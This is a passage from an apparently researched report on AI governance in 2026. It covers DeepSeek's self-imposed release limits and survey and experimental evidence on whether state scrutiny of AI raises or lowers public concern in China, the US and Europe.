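DeepSeek's policy has less to do with nationality, since it compares models with foreign rivals but reserves nothing for Chinese users. Some of its red-line categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs China's working group on AI safety standards, so the company was clearly aware of official thinking. But outside pressure may have come from the EU as well as the Chinese government. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term, and DeepSeek's four areas nearly match the four that the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess. The European Commission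 has been able to enforce the Act since August.

The policy could also help DeepSeek commercially. If the company later wants to sell access to its best model instead of giving it away, it could cite safety as a respectable reason. Other Chinese companies have kept models closed to earn more from them. Webster thinks business was the most likely reason Alibaba, which has a large cloud service, kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed earlier this year. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. For now, DeepSeek has tied its limits to four specific dangers, which would be an awkward way to hide a general retreat from open weights.

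State media have welcomed the companies' restraint. Ma quotes Liu Wei, a Beijing researcher, who describes it as stricter thresholds for frontier models and "not an abandonment of open sourcing". The state media's approval suggests that the government is comfortable with the limits, but it doesn't show whether officials asked for them. Voluntary limits suit Beijing because it gets some protection without giving up the benefits of open models or settling the argument over a general rule.

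The limits also depend on companies' willingness to lose money and attention. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that self-imposed rules will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The conflict will be greatest at L3, because an open model as good as the best closed ones would bring DeepSeek more users and publicity than any other release. The committee that would have to block such a release includes people from the product and operations teams.

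## Whether state scrutiny raises or lowers public concern

In 2026, the governments of China and the United States both looked more closely at their AI companies' models, ownership, staff, funding and foreign dealings. People who learn that officials are checking AI might worry less, or they might conclude that it is dangerous. No published study appears to isolate how this scrutiny affects public opinion. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about AI, experiments on other official precautions, and research on how candidly people in China answer pollsters.

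### Worry, importance and support for regulation

"Public concern" can mean how worried people are about AI, how much the issue matters to them, or how much they want the government to do about it. These do not always go together. In September 2026 the news agency AFP interviewed people on the streets of Shanghai for a story carried by Gulf News. A 50-year-old pharmaceutical worker who gave her name as Jenny wanted tight rules because no business would restrict itself, just as drivers would never ask for red lights. Someone can want tight rules without being afraid of AI.

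AFP also asked about an attack program that could have compromised millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. A small team in California said it had built the program with AI. Xie Zongbo thought the news might be "a good thing" because somebody would now fix the flaw. AFP spoke to only a few people, all of them willing to talk to a foreign reporter, so the interviews can't show how common either view is.

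The wording of a question also affects how much regulation people seem to want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos in which 58 per cent thought advancing science and medicine through AI was more important, while 41 per cent preferred protecting industries through regulation. The surveys covered different countries, but they also gave regulation different purposes, with the first presenting it as protection from harm and the second as protection for industries.

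### How scrutiny could change opinion

State scrutiny could reassure people who trust the government. When they hear that officials are checking AI models, they may worry less and see less need for new rules.

The same announcement could alarm someone else, who assumes officials would not bother to check a harmless product. Scrutiny also gives journalists a reason to write about AI, which may make the subject seem more important even to readers who do not become more afraid of it. People may also see that the state treats AI as a matter of national security and decide to keep their worries to themselves.

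| Effect of scrutiny | Worry people feel | Worry they tell a pollster | Importance of AI to them | Support for more regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reassures | Falls | Falls | Probably falls | May fall |
| It signals danger | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| It puts AI in the news | Depends on the coverage | Depends on the coverage | Rises | Changes little unless worry does |
| It discourages people from speaking | Stays the same | Falls | Seems to fall | People give whatever answer seems safe |

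If a survey measures only worry, researchers cannot tell whether people are reassured or keeping quiet about their concerns, because both lower the reported level of worry. The survey may also show no change when two effects cancel out.

Public concern probably also depends on the reason for the scrutiny. Officials imply that a model is dangerous if they block its release because it failed a safety test, but they imply that the technology is valuable if they stop a foreign company from buying a start-up, as China did with Meta and Manus. Most of China's measures against companies this year were meant to keep technology and engineers in the country, so they should have frightened people less than a failed safety test would.

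State scrutiny can raise or lower public concern only if people hear about it. Reuters learned of the commerce ministry's meetings with AI companies from unnamed sources, so many Chinese people may never have heard of them. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, told AFP that AI safety issues don't "go viral in public in China". In the United States, by contrast, the June export order cut off users' access to Claude Fable 5 in an evening. If scrutiny affects opinion mainly through the news, the effect should be larger in the United States.

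### Surveys that include China

The main international surveys that include China took place in 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and before the 2026 measures. They can show what people in China thought beforehand, but not how people there reacted to the announcement or the measures.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest survey, which began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the Chinese results. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* and The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* give worldwide figures. Edelman (2025), a public relations firm, asked people in five countries whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg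 surveyed 14,239 people, including 2,036 in China in December 2025. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 and supplied its Chinese data to Stanford separately.

| Survey | Question | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Concerned about negative outcomes from AI | 67% | not given |
| KPMG | Risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 10% | not given |
| KPMG | AI regulation is needed | 63% | 70% worldwide |
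| KPMG | Current safeguards are sufficient | 69% | 43% worldwide, asked about laws and regulation |
| Stanford HAI, from Ipsos | AI products make me nervous | Below 50% | 52% worldwide |
| Edelman | Embrace the growing use of AI | 54%, with 10% rejecting it | US 17%, with 49% rejecting it |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | "AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | 5.59 | UK 5.54, US 5.40, India 4.77 |

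Two thirds of the Chinese respondents in KPMG's survey were concerned about bad outcomes, yet only a tenth thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A newspaper could cite the first figure to describe them as worried, or the second to describe them as enthusiastic. None of these questions measures how important AI is to people compared with issues such as wages or housing, so they cannot show whether scrutiny makes AI more important to the public.

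China ranks first in support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey but below the world average in another. Its first place means little, because China's lead of 0.05 over Britain is well within sampling error. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and attribute this to habits in using rating scales.

The survey avoided that problem by making people choose between proposals. Chinese respondents clearly preferred regulation by government to regulation by technology companies, and national rules to international ones. They only slightly preferred safety to innovation. That preference was statistically significant without the survey's weights, which correct for groups underrepresented in the sample, but fell just short of significance with them.

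KPMG's figures also cast doubt on the idea that China's rules reassure people. Only 49 per cent of its Chinese respondents knew of any AI rules in their country, but 69 per cent thought current safeguards were sufficient. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent were satisfied with the safeguards without knowing of any AI rules. Those people may trust the government in general, trust the companies, or have had good experiences with AI.

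Trust in AI has grown in China while the state has regulated the technology. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* reports that 87 per cent of Edelman's Chinese respondents trusted AI in October 2025, up nine points since November 2023. Compulsory registration of chatbots began in August 2023. The timing is consistent with regulation reassuring the public, but the rise could also be because AI products became far more useful in those two years.

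The evidence from the months after Mythos is only anecdotal. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from April 2026, describes the mood of the technology press as "slightly-grudging esteem". Few commentators loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Chinese programmers remained fond of Claude Code, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI".

The people who were worried had different reasons. An anonymous security researcher joked that if the claims were true, half the people in the profession "should just jump into a river", but said the real danger was that attacks would need much less skill. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC worried that Chinese defenders had no access to the model. A writer for Founder Park, a site for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted to be safe. All of them work in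 or write about technology, so their views are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. But if a later poll found more concern about AI in China, that concern could reflect fear of hackers, resentment at being excluded or distrust of an American company.

### What Chinese respondents may hold back

Political scientists have used list experiments to test how candid people in China are. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes this method for asking about sensitive subjects. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

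*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* found that more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. According to the market-research magazine Quirk's, direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 points. When asked directly, 8 per cent said fear of repression kept them from protesting, compared with about 40 per cent in the list version.

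Other researchers doubt that fear explains so much. *Making the List* also used list questions and still found that a majority trusted the government. It found no majority for removing the presidential term limit, which suggests that people will express some reservations. Its results also suggest that some people overstate their trust out of a general habit of fitting in. *In Search of Self-Censorship* found that people in many authoritarian countries skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do, though self-censorship is higher where the top leader faces no electoral competition, as in China.

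These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, since support of 50 to 70 per cent is still a majority. They leave little doubt that some people exaggerate their support. Surveying people online does not solve this problem. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found bias in all four of its measures of support for the government in a web survey, and several of the AI surveys also took place online.

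None of this research was about AI, which is probably a less sensitive subject than the Party. *Do Citizens in Authoritarian Countries Censor Themselves?*, a master's thesis based on a list experiment in Beijing, found that people were more candid about economic questions than about fundamental political ones, so people can probably say they fear losing their jobs to AI. Saying that the country's safeguards are inadequate is closer to criticising the government, so KPMG's figure of 69 per cent for satisfaction with safeguards is more doubtful than its 67 per cent for concern. If people overstated their satisfaction by the full 28.5 points, the true figure would be about 40 per cent, close to the worldwide 43. That is an extreme case, and nobody has measured the bias for this question.

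Official warnings have since made some worries safer to express. The minister of state security has named two American models as a threat, and a Party journal has warned about risks to human survival, so a person who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous is repeating what officials have published. Reported worry could rise in China without anyone feeling more afraid. Criticizing Chinese companies or regulators may still be awkward, so a good survey would ask about them separately.

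### Experiments on official precautions

People often say that rules would reassure them. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72 per cent of respondents to a 2024 British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten points more than in 2022–23. But people can be wrong about how they will react, and the question did not describe any particular rule.

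In experiments on mobile phones, researchers told some participants about official precautions against the electromagnetic fields that phones and masts produce, then measured how risky participants thought the fields were. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* confirmed an earlier finding that such information can increase perceived risk. The information did not increase trust in the protection of public health.

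A later experiment in several countries weakens the case that people take news of precautions as a sign of danger. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) found this effect less often than earlier research did, and the effect was smaller when it appeared. The experiment still found no support for the idea that such news calms people.

Precautions may signal less new danger about AI than they did about phones, because many people had already heard alarming things about AI, whereas few may have thought of phone masts as dangerous. An experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) fits this. It tested labels that tell readers AI produced a text, a kind of warning that China now requires. People who saw the labels were no more concerned about misinformation than people who did not, and their estimated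 concern was 0.014 points lower on a five-point scale. Making AI more prominent was also not enough to change how people judged the content, which is weak evidence against a strong effect from news coverage. But a small label on a text about public policy is much less dramatic than a government ordering a company to withdraw a model.

Together, the experiments offer weaker evidence than people's own predictions that state scrutiny reassures the public. They also suggest that if scrutiny raises concern by signaling danger, the effect is modest, though no participant read about a government inspecting an AI company.

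### When worry comes first

Public concern can also lead to state scrutiny. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, while trust in government made no significant difference. That is only a correlation, but *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an American experiment with 2,142 people that gives some evidence of cause. Participants who saw positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation.

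Public support for regulation does not necessarily lead a government to act. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. President Trump still opposed binding rules months later, and the June measures followed Mythos and a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In China, where leaders face no competitive elections, officials' own fear of American models is a more likely cause of the year's measures than public opinion.

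A new model can also alarm the public and officials at the same time. Public concern and state scrutiny would then rise together even if neither affected the other. This is probably the biggest obstacle to learning anything from the events of 2026, because the most important measures came within months of Mythos.

### American and European opinion around the 2026 measures

The Annenberg survey is a good baseline for the United States because it ended less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement. Only 17 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. No repeat conducted after June appears to have been published. Even a repeat would measure the combined effects of Mythos, the executive order, the export controls and the break-in at Hugging Face.

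Scrutiny is least likely to reassure people who distrust the government doing it. According to Stanford HAI, 31 per cent of Americans in the 2025 Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country included. The share in Singapore was 81 per cent, and China was not included. When Pew Research Center asked instead about regulating AI "effectively", 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government and 47 per cent did not.

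However, a public that trusts its country to regulate AI can still become more nervous about it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share of 25 countries. In the Ipsos surveys, India had the largest rise in nervousness about AI between 2024 and 2025, at 14 points.

The effect of state scrutiny on public concern is even harder to test in Europe. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 54 per cent in nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, days after the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems. If trust in the EU has changed since, it would be hard to tell whether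 people were reacting to stricter rules or to delayed ones. Pew also found that a median of 27 per cent across the 25 countries it surveyed trusted China to regulate AI, but that measures China's reputation abroad, not opinion in China.

### How to measure the effect

Researchers could compare a country that tightens scrutiny with one that does not by asking people in both, before and after the change, whether they are worried about AI.

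| | Worried before | Worried after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that tightens scrutiny | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Country that does not | 38% | 43% | 5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 1 point |

Worry rose by 6 points in the first country, but by 5 points where scrutiny stayed the same. That leaves 1 point for scrutiny to explain, if several assumptions hold:

- Worry would have risen equally in both countries without the new scrutiny.
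- No other event, such as a large cyber attack, affected only one of them.
- The government did not act because worry was already rising faster there.
- News of the scrutiny did not change opinion in the other country.
- The questions and the kinds of people surveyed stayed the same, and people answered as candidly the second time as the first.

The fourth assumption would be hard to defend for the United States and China because each country's press covers what the other does. The last assumption would be hard to defend in China, where people may speak less freely once the state treats AI as a security matter.

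The 1-point rise could also be due to chance. If each of the four surveys questioned a different random sample of 2,000 people, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points, so the true effect could range from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 5. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 37,000 people in each survey.

Whether China's rules appear to raise or lower public concern can depend on which country it is compared with. Stanford HAI reports that between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points in China, 5 in Britain, 10 in France and 12 in Germany. China's registration rule for chatbots began during that period. Comparing China with Britain would suggest that the rule made people 4 points more optimistic, while comparing it with Germany would suggest that the rule made them 3 points less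 optimistic. Germany is a poor comparison because the EU was also adopting its AI Act, but Britain differs from China in far more than its AI rules.

An experiment within one country would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four news stories. Three would be versions of the same story about a powerful new model. The first would not mention the government, the second would add that officials had tested and approved the model, and the third would add that officials had restricted it. The fourth story would be unrelated to AI. Everyone would then answer separate questions about worry, importance and regulation. Comparing answers from the first and fourth groups would show the effect of AI being in the news, and comparing the first three groups would show what official action adds.

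In China, the experiment would also need a list question to detect whether people hide their worry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people agree with 1.6 harmless statements on average, and with 2.1 when the list also includes "I am worried about AI". The difference implies that 50 per cent are worried. If only 38 per cent say so when asked directly, 12 per cent are hiding it. If that gap is wider among participants who read about state scrutiny, scrutiny discourages people from speaking. List questions are imprecise, though. With 1,000 people in each group, the 50 per cent estimate could easily be wrong by 8 percentage points, so the researchers would need many thousands of participants to detect a small change in the gap.
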